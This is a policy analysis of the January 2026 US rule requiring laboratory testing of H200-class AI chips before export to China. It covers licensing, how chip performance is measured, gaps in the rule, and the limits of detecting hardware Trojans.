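# Inspecting Advanced AI Chips Before Export: What It Can and Cannot Control

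## Export controls on AI chips and the decision to inspect

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The United States has restricted sales of its strongest AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it loosened the restriction for the Nvidia H200 and equivalent chips on several conditions, including that an independent laboratory in the United States test each shipment before export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), or the January 2026 rule, sets out these conditions. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses. The White House has called the testing a "security inspection"; pre-export inspection is a plainer name.

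### What the chips do and why the United States restricts them

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training the model means adjusting the weights repeatedly until its output improves. Running it means combining the finished weights with what a user has typed. Both require a huge number of multiplications and additions. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an accelerator does many thousands at once. Developers of the largest models link tens of thousands of accelerators in a single data centre.

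US regulators measure a chip's usefulness for this work mainly by its total processing performance (TPP) and total DRAM bandwidth. TPP is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second, weighted by the length of the numbers involved, so that work on longer, more precise numbers counts for more. Total DRAM bandwidth is how many gigabytes per second the chip can exchange with its memory, which matters because waiting for data slows a processor down. The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those limits, but the top chips of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceed them.

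The H200 is not the best chip an American company can buy. It is still well ahead of what China makes, according to Janet Egan and James Sanders in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They add that Chinese AI companies name the shortage of chips as the main constraint on their progress. The US government therefore targets chips in particular, because they are physical objects, few companies can make them, and a developer short of them has no easy substitute.

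According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the controls are meant to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. The second aim responds to China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state seeks to put commercial advances to military use. This policy makes it hard to sort Chinese buyers into safe and unsafe ones. In a dataset cited by CNAS, nearly three-quarters of the firms that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian companies reporting no state ownership. The H200 doesn't come in separate civilian and military versions either, and the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a system for picking out targets in satellite images.

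### Licences and how BIS reviews them

Most goods leave the United States without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*, a guide within the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sets out how an exporter determines whether a sale needs one. The exporter looks the item up on the Commerce Control List, checks which reasons for control apply to it, and then usually consults a chart to see whether those reasons require a licence for the destination. Separate prohibitions cover certain users and uses, whatever the item. A licence permits a stated transaction and can carry terms, and breaking those terms is itself an offence.

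An exporter that needs a licence must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the likely answer depends on the review policy BIS applies. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other agencies that see the application judge it on its facts, with no presumption of refusal, though they may still refuse. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year from the switch to case-by-case review, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the starting point.

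The January 2026 rule kept H200-class chips under export control but moved those bound for users in China and Macau from the first policy, a presumption of denial, to the second. To qualify, the exporter must make a list of certifications, including one on laboratory testing. The presumption of denial still applies to exporters who will not commit to the testing, to sales of the same chips to Chinese-owned data centres in other countries, and to resales that move the chips from another foreign country to China. CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy, since the administration can change it at any time or approve exports above its limits.

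### Four questions about an exported chip

The regulations tell an exporter to establish some basic facts about any deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security phrases the first four as "What is it?", "Where is it going?", "Who will receive it?" and "What will they do with it?" (A fifth concerns the customer's other activities, such as financing a weapons programme, and matters less here.)

At the time of sale, an exporter answers four questions about a chip: what it is, where it will be, who will use it, and what for. The last three answers are predictions. A data-centre chip works for years afterwards, so a control that is meant to last has to deal with the current answers to all four. One answer can change while the others stay the same more easily than one might expect.

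An AI chip's hardware hardly changes after it leaves the factory, but its location, user and workload can all change. One lorry journey can move it somewhere else. Its user can change without the chip moving, because a data centre's owner can rent out computing time over a network to a customer in another city or country. This is called remote access. The chip's workload can change from one minute to the next, with no sign of it outside the building. The Chinese military could therefore use a tested H200 through a rented account while the chip stays in the data centre named on its licence. That would be diversion, the transfer of an exported chip to a place, user or use that its licence or the law does not allow, even though the chip has not physically moved.

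In late 2024, as CNAS recounts, researchers found that the Chinese technology company Huawei had probably used another firm, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million made-to-order chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei was under US sanctions and could not have ordered them itself. The mistake was about who the customer was, and identifying the chips did not require a laboratory.

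An application under the January 2026 rule has to cover all four questions: what the chip is, where it will be, who will use it and what they will use it for. The exporter states the chip's specifications, which the laboratory confirms, and describes the physical security of the buyer's site. The exporter also certifies that no military or blacklisted party will get access, describes the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) checks on who its own customers are and who owns them, and lists the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Finally, it certifies that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. BIS reserves the right to confirm any of this by whatever methods it thinks fit. But the laboratory checks only the first answer. The other three are given in documents, many of which originate with the Chinese buyer. Inspection has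 to be judged separately on each question, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

### From announcement to rule

The idea of inspecting H200s followed a failed attempt to sell China a weaker chip. In August 2025 BIS approved the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits on exports to China. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying it, citing security concerns. According to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, some White House officials concluded that Nvidia's Chinese competitors had benefited most, and rethought their approach.

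On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government (Fortune, 2025). He said the sales would take place under conditions that "allow for continued strong National Security" (The Washington Times, 2025), but did not say what the conditions were. That day, the Justice Department also announced arrests in a ring accused of smuggling the same chips to China for military use (The Washington Times, 2025).

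The first report of an inspection came a day later, when the Wall Street Journal, citing officials, wrote that the chips would undergo a special security review in the United States. Since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, they would have to cross the Pacific for review and then cross back to reach the buyer. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market-research firm, relayed the report's explanation that this route was related to collecting the 25 percent as an import tariff. A South Korean account of the same report, Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Chips to Undergo US Security Review Before Export to China*, raised the doubt that the security problem is where the chips end up and how people use them, while a review in the United States happens before either.

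On 11 December the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, publicly named the measure when she told reporters that H200s would go to China only after "a security inspection here in the United States" (Yang, 2025, *White House Defends Plans to Send Nvidia AI Chips to China*). She cited the inspection as evidence that the administration still had strict export controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. The agency's press statement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), says the laboratory would verify the product's "performance and security", but the summary at the head of the rule mentions only "performance specifications". The rule has the laboratory confirm the chip's processing speed, its memory bandwidth, the speed of its other connections and the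 amount of memory in its package. None of these is a security property in the usual sense. The rule also contains a "security demonstration", but that is the exporter's description of how the buyer guards its premises. As written, the rule calls for a test of whether a chip's performance matches its paperwork, so the term "security inspection" overstates what the laboratory checks.

In mid-July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress there had been only "minimal exports" to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026).

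### The case for the sales and the case against

The administration argues that sales under controlled conditions strengthen American technology, and Kessler said much the same when the rule came out. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports, citing a person familiar with the deliberations, that Trump had concluded the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. If Huawei's systems are comparable, refusing to sell mostly protects Huawei's home market, while selling earns money for American firms and keeps Chinese developers dependent on American products.

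Critics reply that nobody can enforce the conditions once the chips are in China. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says BIS has "almost zero leverage" at that point, because the H200 has no remote off switch and a buyer that has already received hundreds of thousands of chips has little reason to fear losing the next order. Chris McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that a certification is knowingly false.

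Testing Nvidia chips cannot settle the part of this dispute that concerns Huawei. The comparison that reportedly impressed the White House was between whole systems. Huawei's links 384 chips and Nvidia's links 72, so the systems can perform similarly even though the individual chips do not. The two sides also use very different production figures. Officials reportedly expected Huawei to be able to make millions of its Ascend chips in 2026. CNAS estimated, with wide uncertainty, that China's entire output that year would equal about 390,000 H200s, and that the rule would let in nearly 900,000. If CNAS's production estimate is right, the sales could add more than twice what China would make itself, so it matters a great deal whether the rule's conditions work. If Huawei can make millions of competitive chips, the conditions matter less, because the Chinese military could buy domestic ones.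 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that it would do so anyway, since it would not trust American hardware.

The remaining dispute is about enforcement. IAPS calls the policy's requirements sound but objects that BIS lacks the staff, tools and legal reach to make Chinese companies comply. McGuire would prefer no sales at all but ranks these restrictions above unconditional exports. Their objections concern who will use the chips and for what, where the government has only the certifications to rely on. Neither argues that a laboratory would fail to measure a chip correctly. McGuire also fears that such conditions will create "a false sense of security" around very large sales.

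## How the inspection works under the January 2026 rule

Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants to buy 10,000 H200s. The exporter applies for a licence and promises that a laboratory will test the chips. BIS grants the licence, the laboratory runs its tests and signs a certificate, the exporter files the certificate with BIS, and the chips leave the country. BIS can therefore approve the sale before the laboratory tests the chips, so the test doesn't help it decide who gets a licence.

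### The application and the licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to declare five figures for the chip. Two of them, TPP and total DRAM bandwidth, determine whether the chip falls within the rule. The other three are interconnect bandwidth, copackaged DRAM capacity and peak power consumption at full speed. Interconnect bandwidth is how fast the chip can exchange data with the rest of the system, including other accelerators. It matters because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips. Copackaged DRAM is memory in the same package as the processor, and more of it lets each chip hold more of an AI model. The exporter must also explain any change in these figures since the chip model went on sale or last shipped, so the application should show an upgrade to the H200 even if the name stayed the same.

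The definitions make it hard to leave out a fast memory connection. The exporter must count every link between the chip and its memory, wherever the memory sits, as either DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The rule caps DRAM bandwidth but not interconnect bandwidth, so a designer might prefer to have memory traffic counted as interconnect. BIS would still see the number, however, and could refuse the licence because of it.

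In addition to making statements about American supply, the buyer and the buyer's remote users, the exporter promises that a qualified laboratory will review every shipment "prior to export on an approved license". This wording suggests that the review can take place after BIS approves the license. Another passage strongly supports that reading, since it allows case-by-case review of an application that comes with either the required certification or "a commitment to submit the certificate prior to export". The exporter must also give BIS the laboratory's name and US address before export, so it seems that an application can be filed before a laboratory is named.

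An exporter could test its first shipment early and attach the result, but it would gain nothing, and it can't test later shipments that the factory hasn't made yet. Early testing probably wouldn't help BIS much either, because the difficult judgment at this stage is about the buyer. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If BIS accepted a bad customer in haste, the later test would not correct the mistake.

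BIS estimated that the 100 or so additional applications a year would take 28.3 extra hours in total, or about 17 minutes each. That looks low even by BIS's own figures, since the same notice estimates 29.7 minutes for the standard application form. Either time seems too short to describe a Chinese buyer's customer checks, list its remote users and document American supply. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's note to clients, treats gathering this information as a serious burden on applicants. For the laboratory stage, BIS expected only a "minimal increase" in paperwork, from exporters reporting the results. None of these estimates includes the cost of the testing itself.

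### The test, the certificate and export

Once the exporter has a licence, it brings the chips to the laboratory, which compares them with the figures in the application. BIS names four figures that the laboratory must be able to confirm: TPP, the two bandwidths and the memory capacity. Peak power consumption is not on the list, but the word "including" before the list means the laboratory can check power too.

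The laboratory has to confirm that the chips are "at or below" the declared figures. If the application gives a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, Nvidia's published figure for the H200, a chip that reached 4,700 would pass. A chip that reached 5,500 would fail because the exporter had described a different product, even though the rule's limit is 6,500. Allowing slower chips suits an export control, since the government has no reason to stop a chip for being too slow. It fits less well with the certificate, in which the laboratory must confirm that the declared capabilities "are accurate", so a laboratory with a batch of slow chips would have to decide which of the two standards it was certifying.

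The laboratory need not test all 10,000 chips. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the review can use "a representative sampling of a batch of semiconductors chosen by the lab". This permission appears only in the introduction; the codified regulation calls for the laboratory to review every shipment.

Lawyers have described the sampling in slightly different ways. The law firm Baker McKenzie keeps close to BIS's wording, while Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2026) write in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* that the exporter will provide the laboratory with either all of the chips or "a representative subset". Who chooses the subset matters, because an exporter with something to hide could send only chips that were sure to pass. BIS's wording most naturally gives the choice to the laboratory. To choose properly,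 the laboratory needs access to the whole batch, even if it tests only a small part of it.

The laboratory gives its certificate to the exporter, who submits it through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system. The exporter may then ship the chips. BIS doesn't have to approve the certificate first, and the rule sets no waiting period, so an exporter could apparently file and ship on the same day. BIS's paperwork estimate refers to reporting "the results" of the test, but the regulation requires only confirmation that the declared capabilities are accurate, so a one-page letter with no measurements could be enough.

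BIS has reserved the right to check what exporters certify, and it may have more money for such work. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) pointed to at least $10 million in that year's budget for enforcing the restrictions on advanced chips, and predicted that BIS would check more of the statements in licence applications. But Congress directed that money at end uses and end users, which could leave few people to check the laboratories' work.

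If a shipment fails, the exporter has no certificate and can't lawfully export it under the rule. BIS did not specify what happens next. The laboratory has no stated duty to report the failure to BIS, and the exporter could replace the chips or try a second laboratory. The terms of a particular licence might address this.

The rule also does little to tie the certificate to the chips that are actually exported. BIS doesn't require the laboratory to record serial numbers or seal the shipment after testing. For certain firearms that enter the United States temporarily before being exported again, the same part of the regulations requires a full list with the make, model and serial number of each one. H200s from Taiwan also pass through the United States on their way to China, but the testing provisions don't require such a list. An exporter could record the numbers anyway, and a careful laboratory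 might insist on it.

### Who may do the testing

To qualify, a laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing within US customs territory, and have the expertise to confirm the four specifications. It may not be controlled by a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also may not own part of the buyer, the exporter or any other party to the deal, or benefit from the export beyond its fee.

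These conditions deal well with the most obvious danger, a laboratory under Chinese control or with a share in the profits, but they are looser elsewhere. An American laboratory with a European parent company appears to qualify. The ban on financial stakes covers what the laboratory owns but not who owns it, so on a literal reading a chipmaker could hold shares in the company that tests its chips. BIS surely did not intend this, since the rule's introduction contrasts third-party laboratories with in-house ones and describes the third-party laboratories as "free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers".

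If "any ties" includes past contracts, BIS may have ruled out many of the laboratories best able to do the testing, because a laboratory that knows how to test a data-centre accelerator has quite possibly learned by working for the chip industry. The regulation's narrower wording, on ownership and financial stakes, would allow them. An exporter choosing a laboratory would probably follow the regulation, since only its wording has legal force, but the broader phrase leaves BIS room to object.

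The exporter decides whether a laboratory meets the rule's conditions and gives BIS the laboratory's name. BIS does not approve laboratories in advance, and the rule contains no application form for them or list of accepted ones. It also doesn't require accreditation, such as under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories.

BIS controls the laboratories mainly through its power to revoke their qualification, which it may do "at any time and for any reason" by writing to an exporter or publishing a notice. Any exporter working with that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review, and its applications again face a presumption of denial until it notifies BIS that it has chosen another qualified laboratory. Since the exporter only has to notify BIS, one with a second laboratory lined up might lose very little time.

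This power is strong in one respect, because BIS can use it without proving or even alleging misconduct. Exporters also bear the consequences, so they have a reason to avoid careless laboratories. But BIS has to notice the carelessness first, and its only evidence may be certificates that all show the same result. Revocation suspends the favourable review policy, but BIS did not say whether it affects licences already granted or requires anyone to retest chips still in the country. The rule also doesn't address past shipments, and chips that have already reached China on a bad certificate can't be retested.

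### What the government means by "security"

Officials described the inspection in three ways within about five weeks.

| Date | Who described it | What the chips undergo |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | The White House press secretary, as reported by Yang | "a security inspection" |
| 13 January 2026 | The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security | testing to verify "performance and security" |
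| 15 January 2026 | The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security | review to confirm "technical capabilities and functions" |

Only the third has legal force. If it requires a security test as well as a performance test, the security requirement must come from the word "functions".

A chip could have a hidden function, such as a way for an outsider to disable it or copy its data. The laboratory's task is to confirm the functions "described in the exporter's license application", which would not include a hidden one. Finding a hidden function, unlike measuring speed, would require searching a chip with tens of billions of transistors, and the software that runs on it, for something whose nature the laboratory didn't know. BIS does not ask laboratories for the expertise to do this.

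Washington might not want such a search, either. China's government is the one that has worried about secret functions in Nvidia's chips. Yang recounts that Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to Beijing over possible backdoors after the United States reopened sales of the weaker H20. An American laboratory that found no backdoor would mainly reassure the buyer, if the buyer believed it.

The White House's phrase can be read more generously. The press secretary used it immediately after saying that the administration was keeping Blackwell chips in the United States. A performance test helps with that, because a Blackwell chip labelled as an H200 would run well above the declared figures. She may simply have meant an inspection carried out for national security, which would be a fair description.

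The press release is harder to defend this way, because it lists both performance and security as things to verify. BIS may have written it loosely. It may also have planned to require more through the terms of individual licences, which it doesn't normally publish.

### What the rule leaves open

The rule's largest gap is sample size. BIS asks for a "representative" sample but gives no number, percentage or acceptable rate of error. For an order of 10,000 chips, one laboratory might test five and another 500, and both could sign the same certificate, though the second would have much stronger evidence for it.

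The relation between a batch and a shipment is also unclear. Every shipment needs a review, but the sample comes from a batch, and BIS defines neither word. If an exporter split one batch into ten shipments, a laboratory might think it reasonable to rely on a single sample for all ten.

BIS has not prescribed a test method. This matters most for TPP, a theoretical maximum that a working chip usually falls short of. A laboratory could run the chip and time it, or calculate the figure from the number of processing units and their clock speed. Timing would tend to give a lower figure than calculation, so two honest laboratories could report different figures for the same H200. They would probably agree that it passed, since both figures should be at or below the declared one. A chip that someone had deliberately slowed down would be a harder case, because a timing test would show its current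 speed and might miss what it could do with the restriction removed. The rule doesn't specify whether the laboratory should certify the chip's current speed or its unrestricted speed.

The rule does not explicitly say who picks and pays the laboratory, but the exporter seems to do both. The exporter supplies the laboratory's name, receives its certificate, and reports the replacement if BIS revokes the laboratory's standing. Baker McKenzie advises exporters to engage qualified laboratories themselves and schedule the testing in advance. A laboratory that tests every shipment for one large client has a commercial reason to keep that client happy, and the ban on financial stakes does not address this because it exempts fees.

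Some of these gaps may come from how BIS made the rule. US agencies normally publish a proposal and invite comments before they issue a regulation. Export control law lets BIS skip that step, and it did. Laboratories and chipmakers had no formal opportunity to ask how many chips to test or by what method before the requirement took effect. BIS could still answer those questions in guidance, without changing the rule.

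### What the public knows about the laboratories

As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor any exporter appears to have publicly named a laboratory that tests these chips. BIS doesn't appear to have published guidance for laboratories or any test results, and the rule doesn't require it to publish either. The public might not learn of a revocation, since BIS may announce one in a private letter to the exporter.

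AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of chips to China under the new arrangement before it stopped shipping them. If the exporters followed the rule, BIS has a certificate on file for each shipment. It should know which laboratories signed the certificates, and it could ask how many chips they tested and whether any failed. Outsiders don't have this information, so they can't tell whether the inspections are rigorous or a formality.

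BIS could name the laboratories and publish the number of chips they tested and rejected without identifying any Chinese buyer or revealing a trade secret, since Nvidia already publishes the H200's main specifications. There may be a reason to keep the laboratories' names private, such as protecting them from pressure or theft while they hold valuable chips, but that would not justify withholding the totals.

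## What a laboratory can establish about a chip and a shipment

A competent laboratory can easily tell an H200 from a much stronger chip. It is harder to prove that a chip can do no more than the exporter declared, and harder still to vouch for 10,000 chips after testing a few hundred.

### Calculating total processing performance

The official formula for TPP is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction to the Commerce Control List's entry for AI chips:

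TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip could in theory perform each second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and they make up most of an AI model's computation. Chipmakers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the datasheet figure in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) is usually 2 × MacTOPS. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs.

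Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying that rate by the bit length largely cancels out the difference. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

Nvidia advertises the H200 at 3,958 teraflops for 8-bit numbers. According to a footnote in an early datasheet (Nvidia, 2023), this is the speed "with sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because the model's developer has set the matching weights to zero. BIS counts only dense calculations, which don't use this shortcut, so the right figure is half that, 1,979 teraflops. Multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, and the 16-bit figures give the same result. An exporter who forgot to halve the advertised speed would get 31,664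 and conclude that the H200 was far over the limit of 21,000. Nvidia also sells a slower version for air-cooled servers, the H200 NVL, with a TPP of about 13,364.

AMD lists dense and sparse speeds separately for the MI325X. The dense 8-bit speed is 2,614.9 teraflops, which gives a TPP of 20,919, 0.4 percent below the limit of 21,000. The chip has 304 compute units running at up to 2,100 megahertz, and AMD's figures imply that each unit performs 4,096 operations per clock cycle. Raising the clock speed by about 8 megahertz would bring the TPP to 21,000, and adding two compute units instead would put it slightly over. BIS presumably set the limit with this chip in mind, since the January 2026 rule names the MI325X as a chip it covers.

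BIS also tells exporters to assume that MacTOPS is the highest value the manufacturer claims in its brochure. A more sensible reading than the literal one is that the datasheet supplies the claim and the laboratory checks whether the chips in the shipment match it. Under the literal reading, a laboratory could confirm a chip's TPP from the datasheet alone, and testing the chip would serve little purpose.

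### Measuring bandwidth and memory

To measure total DRAM bandwidth, a laboratory moves large blocks of data between the processor and its memory and times the transfers. The blocks have to be much larger than the chip's cache, a small store of fast memory on the processor side. The MI325X has 256 megabytes of cache, and a test that fit inside it would measure the cache instead of the DRAM. Even a good test gives a result somewhat below the theoretical peak, so the laboratory should also calculate the peak from the width and speed of the memory connection. For the MI325X, 8,192 bits at 6 billion transfers per second is 6,144 gigabytes per second, which AMD rounds down to 6 terabytes. The calculated peak is about 5 percent below the limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second, while the H200's 4,800 is about 26 percent below it.

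Measuring interconnect bandwidth takes more equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as the total transfer rate, in both directions, over all of the chip's inputs and outputs, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. A single accelerator has nothing to exchange data with, so the laboratory needs a server with several accelerators and software that keeps every link busy in both directions. The H200's total is 1,028 gigabytes per second, with 900 over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between accelerators, and 128 over PCIe, the standard connection to the host computer. The MI325X's total is 1,024, from seven links to other accelerators and one to the host, at 128 each.

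The laboratory can compare a chip's interconnect bandwidth only with the exporter's application, because there is no longer a legal limit on it. In October 2023, BIS stopped using interconnect bandwidth to identify restricted chips, according to the National Law Review.

Copackaged DRAM capacity is the easiest of the four to measure. The laboratory writes a known pattern to every memory address and reads it back. It could instead read the capacity from the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs the hardware, but the result would then depend on the firmware reporting accurately. Neither method finds memory that the maker has switched off. Capacity can also change during a product's development. According to HotHardware's *AMD Launches Instinct MI325X AI Accelerator*, AMD first announced the MI325X with 288 gigabytes and then launched it with 256.

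| Quantity | H200 | MI325X | Limit in the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 20,919 | below 21,000 |
| Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,800 | about 6,000 | below 6,500 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,028 | 1,024 | none |
| Copackaged DRAM capacity (GB) | 141 | 256 | none |

The four quantities are more useful together than separately. Nvidia's older H100 has the same peak computing speed as the H200, so a laboratory that tested only speed could not tell them apart. But the H100 has less memory (80 gigabytes) and less bandwidth (3,350 gigabytes per second), so a memory test would distinguish them almost at once. Mistaking an H100 for an H200 wouldn't matter much for export control, since the H100 is the weaker chip.

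A swap in the other direction would be just as easy to detect. The inspection should keep chips like AMD's MI350X out of an MI325X shipment. By AMD's figures, the MI350X has a TPP of more than 36,900 even at 8 bits, a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second and 288 gigabytes of memory, so only a very careless laboratory would certify one as an MI325X.

### Why a speed test cannot prove a ceiling

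A benchmark can show that a chip is faster than declared, but it can't by itself confirm that a chip is no faster than declared. Suppose the laboratory runs its fastest test program on a declared H200 and gets 1,500 teraflops on 8-bit numbers. This shows that the chip's TPP is at least 12,000, but the rule requires the laboratory to confirm the exporter's declaration that it is at most 15,832. The chip could be faster than the test showed, because the program may be inefficient, the chip may be too hot, or someone may have lowered its power limit, which is adjustable up to 700 watts on an H200. A result of 2,500 teraflops would be decisive, because no H200 should be able to reach it.

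To clear a chip, the laboratory needs some reason to believe that the chip cannot run faster than measured. One way to get this is to calculate the chip's theoretical peak by multiplying the number of processing units by the operations each performs per cycle and by the highest clock speed. Chip makers calculate their own peaks this way. AMD's *Peak Theoretical Performance Metrics*, a guide to a different product, multiplies 64 cores by 256 operations per cycle and 1.25 gigahertz to get 20.48 trillion operations per second.

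A laboratory can check one term in this calculation, the clock speed, by measuring it while the chip runs at full load. The maker supplies the other two terms, along with the assurance that the clock will never run faster than it did in the test.

As a cross-check, the laboratory can compare the chip's power consumption with the figure the exporter declared, since a chip with many more multipliers at work would usually draw more power. The comparison works only if the laboratory first sets the power limit to its maximum.

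The cheapest way to establish a chip's maximum performance is probably to identify the model. The laboratory could buy a few H200s from an American dealer unconnected to the exporter and compare their markings, memory, clock speed, power draw and firmware with those of the chips in the shipment. This is practical because the rule, according to its summary, covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. If everything matches, the exporter's chips are very likely ordinary H200s. American customers have used the H200 heavily, and some would surely have noticed if it could run a third faster than advertised. This is an inference from customers' experience, not a measurement, but it is probably better evidence than another benchmark.

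Examining the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, puts a physical upper limit on a chip's transistor count. BIS already uses such a limit in its rules for chip factories. A factory can multiply a die's area by the maximum number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. The true count may be well below the result but can't exceed it. If the result is below a threshold, in most cases 30 billion transistors, the factory need not presume that the chip is restricted.

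The same reasoning is less useful for the H200. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, an independent specification page, lists a die of 814 square millimetres with 80 billion transistors. Die area limits the number of transistors, but a designer can use them for multipliers or for cache, and only the multipliers raise TPP. Recognising a die also does not always identify the product. AMD, for example, builds the MI300X, the MI325X and the MI300A as variants of one modular design. An X-ray of the package would show the size and number of the dies and leave the chip usable. Opening the package shows much more, but the exporter can no longer sell that chip, which is worth tens of thousands of dollars.

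### Lasting and removable limits

Chipmakers often sell chips that could do more than their specifications state. A large die rarely comes out flawless, so designers include spare processing units and switch off the faulty or surplus ones. They may also limit a chip's speed to sell it at a lower price or to satisfy a regulator. A buyer who could turn the surplus units back on or remove the speed limit would have a more powerful chip than the one the laboratory tested.

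How likely that is depends mostly on where the limit is set. Some makers blow fuses in the silicon at the factory. Software can't restore a blown fuse, but the fuse may only record a setting that the firmware enforces, in which case the limit depends on the firmware. A limit in firmware lasts as long as the chip loads only versions the maker has signed. A limit in the driver, the program on the host computer that controls the chip, is weaker still, because the owner can change any software on that computer.

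A limit on what a chip can do may be bypassed after the chip is sold, as happened with Nvidia's mining limiter. In 2021 the company began selling gaming cards that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed it down, so that more cards would go to gamers. Nvidia soon accidentally released a driver that lifted the limit, and independent programmers, who were hobbyists and miners with ordinary computers, later found ways round it. A Chinese cloud company with thousands of H200s could have a team of engineers work for years on removing a similar limit, out of reach of American courts.

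The H200 doesn't seem to have much to unlock. EvoKernel lists 132 working processing blocks. At the same clock speed, the chip would need about 44 more to reach a TPP of 21,000, and it's hard to believe that Nvidia leaves a quarter of the die unused. The MI325X needs only two more compute units, so spare units could matter there. Even so, a few extra units would put it over the legal limit without much changing what the buyer could do with it.

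The worrying case would be a powerful chip that its maker had slowed down specially for China. Another part of the rule discourages this by capping the total TPP of a model sent to China and Macau at half the total American customers have received of that model. A version with no American customers therefore could not be exported there.

A laboratory can still examine how a chip model's limits work. It could ask the maker for design documents, try unlocking tools available online, and attempt to load altered firmware. This is slow specialist work, but it would be needed only once per model and again after a significant firmware change. Failing to remove a limit would be useful to know, but would fall well short of proving that nobody can.

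### Detecting hidden changes to the hardware

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, and none of the four measurements would reveal one. The usual way to look for a Trojan is to grind and etch the chip to expose its lowest layer, photograph that layer with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the design.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on four real chips, with features from 90 nanometres down to 28. One group made 40 small changes among 3.4 million cells, the basic building blocks of a circuit. The other group found 37 of the changes but also raised about 500 false alarms, some of them caused by specks of dust. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where the second group found only half of the cells that the first had swapped for others. Puschner and colleagues concluded that detection works well if the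 images are good enough.

Later work on the same images suggests that better microscopes may not be enough. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) describe a better comparison program that missed none of the planted changes. But on all four chips they found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look the same, or nearly the same, in the images. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres. They used such pairs to design a backdoor for a small open-source processor that would give an attacker privileges the processor is supposed to withhold. They add that a more sensitive kind of microscopy could tell some of the pairs apart but would be expensive to use on a whole chip.

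The H200 is also much larger, at 814 square millimetres. Photographing the 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours for slightly less than one square millimetre. At that pace, one microscope would need about three and a half years of continuous work to photograph the H200, and the real figure would be higher because its features are much finer. More microscopes would shorten the job, but the laboratory would also need Nvidia's confidential design files to compare with the images. The process would destroy the chip, so the result would apply to the other chips in the shipment only if they were identical to it.

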